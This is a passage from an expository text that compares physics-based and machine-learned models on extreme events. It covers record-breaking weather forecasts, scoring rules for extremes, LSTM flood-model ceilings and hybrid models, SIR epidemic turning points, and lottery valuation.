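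Noise in real data is always limited in size. If no patient in the example takes more than 2 above the prescribed dose, the data don't show what happens at a dose of 20. The analyst also has to know whether the noise is in the dose taken or in the measurement of the outcome. When patients take up to 1 more or less than prescribed, outcomes run from 1 to 9 at a prescribed dose of 2 and from 81 to 121 at a prescribed dose of 10, so a spread that widens as the curve gets steeper is a clue that the noise is in the dose. But an instrument that is less precise at high readings would produce a similar pattern, and its errors would give no information about higher doses.

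## Physics-based and learned forecasts of record-breaking weather

In weather forecasting, written equations and learned models can be compared unusually directly and on a large scale, because both forecast the same places and hours and the outcome is known within days. On most days the best learned models are now at least as accurate as the equations. Researchers disagree about which is more accurate on record-breaking days, when warnings matter most and a model fitted to past weather has to predict conditions outside the range of the local data.

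### Two ways to compute tomorrow's weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity. Equations for the motion and heating of air determine how these values change over a short time, and a computer applies them repeatedly until it reaches the day being forecast. The leading example is HRES, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs with boxes about 9 km wide in 137 layers. Nobody can follow the whole calculation ("The case for trusting tests over readable assumptions"), but the equations are the same at 45°C as at 25°C, even if 45°C would break the local record.

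GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this 40 times gives a ten-day forecast. Its designers trained it to reduce the squared error on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, using data from 1979 onwards. Pangu-Weather and FuXi work in a similar way. Such models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based model needs a supercomputer.

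Learned forecasts depend partly on physics-based models. ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with an older version of its physics-based model, and most learned models still start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system produces.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

The dispute began with *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). For each point on a world grid and each calendar month, the researchers found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any more extreme value in 2018 or 2020 as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave could produce many of the heat records.

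Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). All three learned models predicted wind better than HRES. But on record days, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold days. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, while HRES's errors grew much less or stayed level.

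Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models extrapolate poorly, as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in the training data. This resembles how some networks level off outside their data ("How each kind of model behaves beyond its data"). In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events. The study covered only deterministic models, which give one number for each place and time. Physics World reported that the team was now testing probabilistic ones.

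### Why a perfect average looks too low

A model trained on squared error learns to predict an average. If tomorrow's temperature could be 36°C or 40°C with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38°C, even though 38°C will not occur. Average forecasts are less extreme than many of the possible outcomes, so judging them only on extreme days makes them look inaccurate.

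If the next day's temperature on many days follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, the ideal forecast of the mean is 38°C every time. The table shows how this forecast would look to someone who checked only the days above a certain temperature.

| Days checked | Share of all days | Their average temperature | Apparent error of a forecast of 38°C |
|---|---|---|---|
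| Above 40°C | 2.3% | 40.4°C | 2.4°C too low |
| Above 41°C | 0.13% | 41.3°C | 3.3°C too low |
| Above 42°C | 0.003% | 42.2°C | 4.2°C too low |

There is no cap here, and no forecaster with the same information could give a better average. The apparent error still grows by about 0.9°C for each extra degree, much as it would with a cap.

Real forecasts change from day to day, which weakens the effect. Suppose that summer afternoons at one site average 30°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, and that an ideal two-day forecast has errors with a standard deviation of 1°C. On days that reach 40°C, the forecast is then about 0.6°C too low on average, and the shortfall grows by only 0.06°C for each extra degree. At a longer lead time, with errors of 3°C, the shortfall would grow by 0.56°C per degree. If forecasts were capped at the old record, it would grow by a full degree. A shortfall that grows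 with the margin above the record could therefore come from either a cap or ordinary forecast error. The rate of growth is more useful for telling the two apart.

Selecting days by their outcome also doesn't explain why HRES did better on them. HRES produces one possible course of the weather, not an average. If it drew a temperature at random from the same distribution, with a mean of 38°C, its forecasts for the days that turned out above 40°C would still average 38°C, because the random draw has no connection with the later weather. They would be 2.4°C too low on average, like the ideal average, and their squared error would be larger. So HRES must have had some other advantage on record days. It might predict too many extremes or contain better information about those days, or the data used to check the forecasts might favour it.

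Zhang and colleagues knew about the first possibility, so they ran a second test on cases where the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the old record. HRES again did better. Later studies examined all three possibilities.

### Scores that count false alarms

An outcome-conditioned score uses only the cases in which an extreme event happened. If x is the forecast, y the observed value and t the old record, the version for squared error is

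$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i:\,y_i>t_i}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

where m is the number of records that occurred. False alarms cost nothing, because the days on which they happen are left out. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues, in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), pointed out that under such a score "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The problem isn't confined to weather. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether it had predicted demand well. If the manager asks only on such days, even well-calibrated forecasts will seem too low.

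A threshold-weighted score includes every day but looks only at the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. For a forecast that gives probabilities, the usual one is

$$\int_{t}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

where F(z) is the stated probability that the temperature will be z or lower. At each temperature above the record, the formula takes the squared difference between this probability and what happened, as the Brier score does, and then adds up the results.

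For example, suppose the record is 40°C, and a forecast gives a 20% chance of 42°C and an 80% chance of staying below 40°C. The score is 1.28 if the temperature reaches 42°C and 0.08 if it stays below the record. If the 20% is correct, the average is 0.32. A forecaster who said 50% would average 0.50, and one who said 0% would average 0.40, so reporting the true probability gives the best average score. But if only the days that reached 42°C were scored, a forecaster who always said 100% would get a perfect score of zero, while one who correctly said 20% would get 1.28.

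Squared error also has a threshold-weighted version for forecasts that give a single number. The table compares the penalties when the record is 40°C.

| Forecast | Observed | Outcome-conditioned penalty | Threshold-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 41°C (a missed record) | 4 | 1 |
| 41°C | 39°C (a false alarm) | not counted | 3 |
| 41°C | 42°C (a correct warning) | 1 | 1 |
| 38°C | 39°C (no record) | not counted | 0 |

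This version penalises the false alarm three times as heavily as the equivalent miss. It also rewards forecasts of the average, which suits models trained on squared error. So each of these scores is biased in its own way when used to compare a model that predicts averages with one that predicts a single possible course of the weather.

### One set of forecasts, several rankings

A follow-up, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applied several scores to the same forecasts. It compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Aurora, on the records of 2022. HRES was generally best for heat, cold and wind with the outcome-conditioned score. With the threshold-weighted squared error, it was much worse than all three learned models at longer lead times, and Aurora was usually best.

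HRES missed 47% of heat records and GraphCast missed 70%. But HRES predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, while GraphCast predicted 40% fewer. The table converts the published rates into counts per 100 records that occurred over land, combining lead times of one to ten days.

| Model | Heat records caught | Heat false alarms | Wind records caught | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
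| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

If a city issued a warning whenever the forecast exceeded the record, then for every hundred heat records it would catch 23 more with HRES than with GraphCast, but it would also issue 69 more false alarms. HRES would be the better choice only if a missed record did more than three times as much harm as a false alarm. That seems likely for a deadly heatwave, although people may start to ignore warnings that are wrong two times out of three.

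If GraphCast's forecasts of extremes are regularly too mild, the city could also issue a warning when the model predicts a temperature slightly below the record. Biegert and colleagues split the threshold-weighted error into two parts, one for how well forecasts distinguish between cases and one for how well their values match what happens (calibration). The models distinguished between cases about equally well, except for Pangu-Weather, which was somewhat worse. Most of the difference in scores came from calibration, which a correction can often improve.

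An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026), made this correction before comparing the models. It converted each single-number forecast into probabilities, based on what happened when the same model gave similar numbers, so a model that was always 2°C too low would not be penalized for it. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including records. However, the paper fitted the correction to the same year it scored, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contained, and a forecaster could not have used all of it in real time.

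HRES predicted more heat records than occurred, which therefore explains some of its lead in the first study. This can't explain its lead on wind, because HRES predicted wind records about as often as they occurred and still caught roughly four times as many as GraphCast.

### Learned ensembles

Weather services usually represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or vary in other small ways. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability is 20%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, and their designers train them to reproduce the whole range of possible outcomes, often with a proper scoring rule. Comparing a learned ensemble with a physics-based one avoids comparing an average forecast with a single possible course of the weather.

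*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using threshold-weighted scores and records taken from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021. At two days' lead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat records and 34 to 41% better for cold records. By day ten, the advantage for heat had shrunk to between 2 and 10%.

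The researchers then raised the threshold above the old record, measuring the increase in local year-to-year standard deviations of a month's highest temperature. At two standard deviations above the record, the learned ensembles' advantage in forecasting heat two days ahead rose to between 55 and 62%.

Only 28 cases were that extreme, each one grid point at one hour, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28, two of the learned ensembles scored worse on their full forecasts than the physics-based one. Google's WeatherNext 2 was 18% worse, and GenCast-mini, a small version of another Google model, was 20% worse. The improvement came mostly from days without such a record. The physics-based ensemble had given these extreme temperatures a probability about eight times their actual frequency, and the score penalised it for every false alarm.

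Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it is weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. A model that could not forecast beyond the old record would never raise a false alarm about a new one, so it could beat a model that raised many. The forecast probabilities are better evidence. The four learned ensembles predicted the heat records broken by the widest margins between 0.64 and 2.5 times as often as they happened, so none of the ensembles had a hard cap at the local record.

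The results for cold are stronger because they come from events that took place. In the 203 cases at two units below the old record, all four learned ensembles had smaller threshold-weighted penalties than the physics-based ensemble at two days' lead. WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74.

Results for wind were less consistent. At two days, three of the learned ensembles were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based one on wind records, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. At ten days and the most extreme threshold, only ArchesWeatherGen still outperformed the physics-based ensemble.

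### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature at every point on a world grid, so researchers check forecasts against an estimate. Two such estimates are ERA5 and the HRES analysis, which is the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. They also ran versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the HRES analysis and scored all the forecasts against that analysis. HRES was still more accurate for record-breaking weather.

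Van Velthoven and colleagues rechecked the single-number forecasts for 2020, changing only the data they compared them with. The table shows typical errors (root mean squared) two days ahead. Both columns use the same forecasts for the same days, which are those that ERA5 counts as records.

| Record and model | Error against ERA5 | Error against the HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
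| Heat, GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |
| Wind, HRES | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| Wind, GraphCast | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |

For heat records, each model is more accurate than the other when judged against the data it is most closely tied to. The same reversal appeared for cold records and for temperatures on ordinary days, so it is little evidence about extremes in particular. For wind, HRES was more accurate on observed records whichever data the researchers used. This is the best remaining evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, although it also depends on how the cases are chosen. In cases where HRES and a learned model both predicted a wind record, the learned model was more accurate against ERA5.

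The two estimates, ERA5 and the HRES analysis, often disagree about whether a record occurred. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted about 623,000 heat records over land in ERA5 for 2022 and 796,000 in the HRES analysis, with only 317,000 in both. The HRES analysis resolves mountains in more detail, so it can include a valley record that ERA5 smooths out.

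Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and the full version of GenCast, both adapted to the HRES analysis. When checked against that analysis, the two models' forecasts of heat records three days ahead had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. When checked against ERA5, the learned ensembles kept this advantage for forecasts valid at noon Greenwich time but lost it for those valid at midnight.

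The researchers also tested the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own records from 1979 to 2017. The learned ensembles again did better, with Brier scores for records that were 7 to 10% better at 72 hours and 16 to 19% better at 84 hours. About 62% of station records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with about 51% for the learned ones, which shows how hard records are to predict even for the better ensembles. The check isn't fully independent, because both ERA5 and the HRES analysis use station readings. A thermometer reading can also differ from the average over its grid square. Still, the results make it unlikely that the learned ensembles' advantage on heat comes only from a favorable choice of data.

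Wessel and colleagues corrected the physics-based ensemble with a short formula fitted to its errors in 2018 and 2019, with separate coefficients for each place and lead time. In a check against the HRES analysis for 2022, the correction reduced the share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast from around 40% to between 9 and 16%, about the same as for the learned models. The ensemble's Brier score for records three days ahead improved by 14%, still less than the learned models' improvement. This hybrid combines physical equations with a correction that has only a few parameters and that forecasters can read.

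Wessel and colleagues say HRES did well in earlier studies because it is a single run that doesn't shrink towards the average. They found that on record days HRES was above the mean of the physics-based ensemble more than 80% of the time. But if HRES were a random member of that ensemble, it would be above the mean only about half the time on those days, as the example with 38°C suggests. HRES seems to have had some further advantage, perhaps from its finer grid or from being checked against its own analysis.

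### Storms stronger than any in the training data

All these tests used the weather that happened to occur. A sharper test of extrapolation is to remove extreme events from the training data and see whether the model can still predict them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, which some of them had carried out earlier with a model called FourCastNet. A version trained without any tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale, could not forecast category 5 storms. Another version, trained with these storms removed from only one ocean basin, either the Atlantic or the Pacific, forecast category 5 storms with some skill everywhere, including in that basin.

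They call the second result translocation, meaning that a model applies to one region what it learned from similar events in another. The first version would have needed extrapolation, which they define as predicting a strong event after training only on weaker ones.

Forecasts of the heavy rain in Dubai in April 2024 seem to be a natural example of translocation. In ERA5, 60 mm fell in 12 hours over an area 100 km across, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast and another learned model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm. FuXi got the timing and place right but predicted less than 33 mm. Storms of this kind are common further from the tropics, and the training data contained many similar ones elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. Sun and colleagues checked which parts of the map influenced the forecasts and retrained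 the models on altered data. They found signs of translocation but none of extrapolation. ECMWF found that its physics-based model had also predicted the storm well, so the case doesn't favour either kind of model.

Newer learned ensembles predict cyclone paths very well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN also located the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds in the first days of the forecast, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10%.

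A learned model may forecast winds that are too weak because of its training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a network trained on it learns from storms that are too weak. FGN and GenCast received further training on the HRES analysis, which has stronger winds, but this did not remove the error. The error would matter a good deal when a town is judging whether its roofs will hold, but less when it is judging whether the storm will arrive.

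### What a local record tests

When a town breaks its heat record, a learned model's global training data usually includes many hotter days from other places. The studies define records by month, so a mild January afternoon can also break one at a temperature that would be ordinary in May. In the x² example, predicting these records is closer to predicting at x = 7 with a gap in the data than to predicting at x = 20.

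Weather that breaks the old record for a place may still fall within the range of a model's training data for that place. Biegert's group set its records with data up to 2017, but Aurora's training included weather from 2018 to 2020, when some of those records were broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a later cut-off of 2021, the last year in WeatherNext 2's training data. GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018.

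Weather can also be unfamiliar without breaking any record. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted 104 typhoons by the shape of their paths. Pangu-Weather's position errors were 13.5% smaller than those of ECMWF's model for the 83 ordinary typhoons, but 9.4% larger for the 14 that turned suddenly. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since Pangu-Weather was 33% better on the seven typhoons that looped, which were rarer still. Neither the 9.4% nor the 33% figure is very certain, because each comes from so few storms.

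The local record is still a sensible test of a model for people who issue warnings, because hospitals, drains and power lines are built for local conditions. The studies of 2026 give them good reason to use learned ensembles for record heat a few days ahead, but less reason to rely on them for extreme wind. The studies don't show how a learned model would handle an event stronger than any of its kind in the global data, which Sun and colleagues call a global gray swan. Finding out would require more experiments like the one that left cyclones out of the training data. Sun and colleagues did not repeat it with GraphCast or AIFS because retraining either model from scratch would have taken too much computing.

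## Comparisons on floods, epidemics, human choices and AI performance

Hydrologists have tested river models by removing extreme events from the training data, refitting the models, and checking whether they could still predict those events. The same test would have required too much computation with GraphCast. Comparisons on epidemics, human choices and AI systems are less direct, but they help distinguish the benefits of a model's structure from those of more data.

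### Floods left out of the training data

A flood model uses the weather and features of the land, such as slope and soil type, to predict how much water leaves a catchment, the area that drains into a river. Hydrologists often state the flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment. A flow of 1 mm a day from a catchment of 100 km² is about 1.2 cubic metres a second.

Structured models treat the catchment as a set of stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Rain fills the stores, and water drains from them according to written rules. The simplest store is a linear reservoir, which releases a fixed share of its contents each day. If the share is a fifth, a store with 50 mm releases 10 mm and one with 500 mm releases 100 mm.

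The usual learned model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes the weather one day at a time and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. Engineers usually fit one LSTM to hundreds of catchments at once.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested the common belief that such networks become unreliable in extreme floods. They used 498 American catchments and compared four models:

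- an ordinary LSTM
- an LSTM that must conserve water, so that all the rain it receives has to stay in a store or leave
- the Sacramento model, a structured model with a few stores
- the US National Water Model, a much more detailed simulation of land and rivers

For the main test, they fitted the first three models only to years whose largest flood was of a size expected at least once every five years. They then tested the models on years with bigger floods. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

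$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (o_t - p_t)^2}{\sum_t (o_t - \bar{o})^2}$$

where o is the observed flow, p the predicted flow and ō the average observed flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the average scores 0. The table shows median results.

| Model | NSE, ordinary split by date | NSE, years with large floods | Bias in the highest 2% of flows, years with large floods |
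|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| LSTM that conserves water | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

The scores are higher in flood years because flows vary more, which makes the average flow a less accurate baseline. All four models underestimated high flows, but the LSTM did so the least. It also had the smallest average error on yearly flood peaks, except for floods expected once every 25 to 50 or 50 to 100 years, where the National Water Model was slightly better. The National Water Model had an advantage because its developers had adjusted it to data from 2009 to 2013, including the floods, and those years overlap with the test period.

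Frame and colleagues found the reverse of the common belief that learned models deteriorate more than well-adjusted physical ones on events beyond their training data. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites their paper as evidence for that belief.

The result is weaker evidence about extrapolation than it seems. Frame and colleagues defined a large flood separately for each catchment, so a flow that is extreme in a dry catchment may be common in a wet one. The LSTM learned from all the catchments together and could apply what it learned in one to another, much as GraphCast seems to have done with the rain in Dubai. The Sacramento model learned each catchment only from that catchment's own records, so the two models differed in the amount of data they learned from as well as in type.

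Requiring the LSTM to conserve water made its predictions worse. The researchers had expected it to help in unprecedented storms, when an ordinary LSTM can fail to account for the extra rain. Errors in the rainfall records may be one reason. If the gauges miss a third of a storm's rain, a model that conserves water cannot add the missing third, while an ordinary LSTM can learn to compensate.

### A ceiling below the largest flood in the data

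Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, trained LSTMs on 196 Swiss catchments and kept the known floods in the training data. They created bigger storms for 25 of these catchments by replacing the rain on some of the wettest days with the amounts engineers use when designing for storms expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

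The LSTMs never predicted a flow of more than 60 mm a day, no matter how much rain was put in, even 1,000 mm a day for several days. The training data included a flow of 183 mm a day, from a flood in central Switzerland in August 2005, so the networks could not reproduce a flood they had been trained on.

The limit comes from the arithmetic inside the network. An LSTM has a number of units, 64 in this case, and each unit updates its memory c every day:

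$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here g is the new information from the day's weather, and it always lies between −1 and 1. The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates each day. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i how much new information to add, and the output gate o how much of the memory to pass on. The function tanh also stays between −1 and 1, however large c becomes, so each unit's output h does too. The network then predicts the flow by adding up these outputs with fixed weights:

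$$\text{flow} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k h_k \;<\; b + \sum_{k=1}^{64} |w_k|$$

The right-hand side does not depend on rainfall, so the prediction has a ceiling however heavy the storm. If b were 2.6 mm and the weights had an average size of 1.1 mm, the ceiling would be 73 mm a day, which was the average for the Swiss networks. Training could have raised the ceiling by making the weights larger. But only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01% of the total, had flows above 73 mm, and larger weights might have made the predictions for the other days worse.

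The ceiling of 73 doesn't explain why the predictions stopped at 60. In storms lasting one day, many units were still well short of their limits. Baste and colleagues found that the gates kept most of the extra rain out of the memory. Suppose training has given one unit an input gate of

$$i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2 - 0.02\,r)}}$$

where r is the day's rain in millimetres. The gate lets in 73% of the new information when r is 50 but only 2% when r is 300. Such a gate may work well for ordinary rain, and no training example shows what it should do at 300 mm.

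Larger networks and more varied data raised the limits, as the table shows, but the highest predictions remained far below the largest flows in the training data.

| Units | Training data | Ceiling from the weights (mm a day) | Highest prediction in the tests | Largest flow in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 | Switzerland and the US | 194 | 110 | 299 |

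Penalising the largest errors more heavily raised the ceiling to about 101 mm, but the highest predictions did not rise to match, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75. Replacing tanh with a function that has no upper limit made training unstable.

The study compared the LSTMs with a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, a structured model with several water stores. On ordinary days the hybrid was less accurate than the LSTMs, with a median NSE of 0.79. In the three most reactive catchments, the design rainfall increased by 39% between the 50-year and the 300-year storm. The hybrid's predicted flow increased by 51% and the LSTM's by 6%.

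Hydrologists expect a larger share of rain to run off in a very heavy storm, because the soil fills with water. The LSTM implausibly predicted a smaller share. The hybrid predicted a roughly constant share because its stores are linear reservoirs, so its predictions may also be too low. The storms were hypothetical, so the experiment can show which predictions are believable but not which are correct.

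This ceiling is compatible with Frame's results because it matters only for flows close to it. The LSTM gave sensible predictions in Swiss catchments where little rain runs off. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, ran a test like Frame's on a hybrid model. The hybrid performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases, but had slightly smaller errors in the most extreme floods and could predict higher peaks.

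### Flood models since 2025

A hybrid model from Pennsylvania State University has a clearer lead over an LSTM on rare floods. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation beyond the limits of traditional and data-driven models* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, 2026) describes an hourly version of HBV with parameters learned from data across the country. Across a standard set of American catchments, its median NSE was 0.71, slightly below the hourly LSTM's 0.73. But for floods expected less than once a century, the LSTM's typical error in peak height was 59%, and the hybrid's was about a third smaller.

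The researchers also counted how often each model predicted the peak of a flood expected less than once in 50 years to within 20% of its height and three hours of its time. Their hybrid did so 33% more often than the National Water Model, which did so almost twice as often as an LSTM system built for operational use. That LSTM system performed poorly, with a median NSE of only 0.36. Yang's team built the hybrid it was testing. The stronger hourly LSTM used different rainfall data, so better rain measurements may explain part of the hybrid's lead over it.

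In one check, the team kept the data the same but removed the part of their model that lets heavy rain run off when it falls faster than the soil can absorb it. The overall NSE barely changed, but the errors in flood peaks grew, especially in small, dry catchments. A written rule can therefore matter a good deal in extreme storms even if it barely affects the average score.

A fully structured model now performs about as well as learned models on ordinary days. In *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, Xia (2026) started with a simple model with a few water stores and improved it step by step with the help of AI agents. Each change had to conserve water, let it flow only from higher to lower potential, and rest on a stated hypothesis about the land. The finished model has 35 parameters for each catchment and no neural network in its daily calculation. The table gives its median NSE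 in years that Xia did not use for fitting.

| Catchments | Structured model | Two LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

Xia developed the model without the Australian catchments, which are drier than the others, so the Australian row tests whether the model's form works on a new continent. On the British and American catchments, averages of three LSTMs still scored higher than the equivalent average of structured models, by 0.012 at most. These scores cover all kinds of days, so they are weak evidence of how well the models predict record floods.

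Physics-based models can still produce physically impossible results. Li and colleagues ran up to 37 small tests on each of 32 models, such as adding a storm and checking where the water went. Physics-based models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%. One physics-based model held 363 mm of water in soil that had room for only 320 mm. In another test, 380 mm of water was withdrawn for human use, and most of the models to which the test applied did not account for it.

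These tests also included an LSTM from the same family as the model used in a global flood-forecasting system. When the researchers added 526 mm of rain, the LSTM predicted only 35 mm of runoff, although the soil could hold at most 320 mm. They had to supply some of the LSTM's inputs artificially, so the operational system might do better. They could not check whether it conserves water, because it outputs only river flow.

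Models with basic faults can also score well. In one of Li's experiments, a simple model with a hidden 15% water loss still reached an NSE of 0.93. Xia cites work in which hybrids with deliberately damaged stores fitted the data almost as well as intact ones, because the network compensated for the damage. A store labelled "groundwater" in a hybrid may therefore not behave like groundwater.

An LSTM's flood forecast can be too low without looking wrong. Forecasters often train several networks from different starting weights and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, did this with ten LSTMs for rivers in western Canada. The typical error was about twice what the disagreement suggested on ordinary days, and about 18 times what it suggested on days when the river rose above its highest level in the training data. The networks had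 the same limits, so they agreed on forecasts that were too low.

The figure of 18 comes from days chosen by their outcome, which makes any forecast look worse, so Gallant and Wilson also grouped days by predicted flow. The mismatch still grew, from about 2 to about 4 for the highest tenth of predictions.

### Epidemics that change direction

The SIR equations introduced earlier are the standard structured model of an epidemic, known as a compartment model. In full, they are:

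$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The equations assume that people mix at random. β is again the transmission rate and γ the recovery rate. The number of infected people grows while βS/N is greater than γ, and peaks when the susceptible share of the population, S/N, falls to γ/β.

In the earlier example of a disease that doubles every week and stays infectious for five days, β is 0.299 a day and γ is 0.2. The model predicts a peak when S/N reaches 0.67, after a third of the population has been infected. It can produce an earlier peak only if someone changes a parameter.

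During COVID-19, the assumption that β stays constant failed. People stayed at home when they heard about deaths or when governments told them to, and went out again when the danger seemed to have passed. Suppose 1,600 people are infected in a large city, and contacts suddenly fall by 40%. β drops to 0.179, which is below γ, so the epidemic shrinks even though almost everyone is still susceptible. Four weeks later, about 900 people are infected. A forecast using the old β would have predicted about 25,600.

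Modellers can let the equations change over time, as Dandekar and Barbastathis did with their quarantine network, but this describes a change only after it has happened. To predict the next change, a model needs an assumption about what people will do, such as how strongly they will react to news of deaths. SIR has an obvious place for this assumption, but the modeller has to supply the value.

A statistical model that extends the recent trend makes the same error, even though β does not appear in it. A learned model might do better if its inputs include early signs of a change, such as travel data. But it would have learned how travel relates to infections from earlier waves. If people responded to the next wave by wearing masks and travelling as usual, the travel data would show no change and the forecast would miss the turn in infections.

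The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of all these kinds during the pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020. According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it had gathered forecasts from 110 models by May 2022. Teams submitted their forecasts before the outcomes were known, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them.

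The Hub is less suited to comparing types of model because teams could use any method, data and assumptions. If a compartment model beat a neural network, the reason could be its equations, its data on hospital admissions, or its team's good guess about when a state would close its schools. A fair comparison would give both models the same data and the same assumption about behaviour.

The Hub also combined the submissions into an ensemble, which *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* describes as the median of all the models' forecasts at each level of probability. A median protects against a few wild forecasts, but it can also suppress a few good ones at a turning point, because it changes direction only when about half of the models do. If five models predict 800, 1,000, 3,000, 3,200 and 3,500 cases, the median is 3,000, even if the two that predict a fall are right.

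From February 2021, the Hub also produced an ensemble that weighted models by their past performance. This could help if some teams are consistently better, but after a long rise the weights may favour models that extend the trend when it is about to end. Programs written by a language model have since beaten an official ensemble, though only on past data ("Explicit models written with the help of learned ones").

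### Choices between lotteries

Economists study attitudes to risk by asking people to value simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $20. A short structured model assumes that people value an amount x at x^a, where a below 1 means that they dislike risk. The sure amount that someone finds as good as a 50% chance of winning x is then

$$\left(0.5\,x^{a}\right)^{1/a} = x \times 0.5^{1/a}$$

If a is 0.8, the chance of $20 is worth about $8.40. The model has one parameter, which an economist can estimate from a few answers.

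A random forest could learn the same values without the formula, as well as habits that the formula leaves out, such as a preference for round numbers. But suppose all its training lotteries had prizes of up to $20, and nobody valued one above its prize. The forest could then never predict more than $20. For a 50% chance of $200, the formula predicts $84. If people are more cautious with larger sums and value this lottery at $60, the formula is wrong by $24 and the forest by at least $40.

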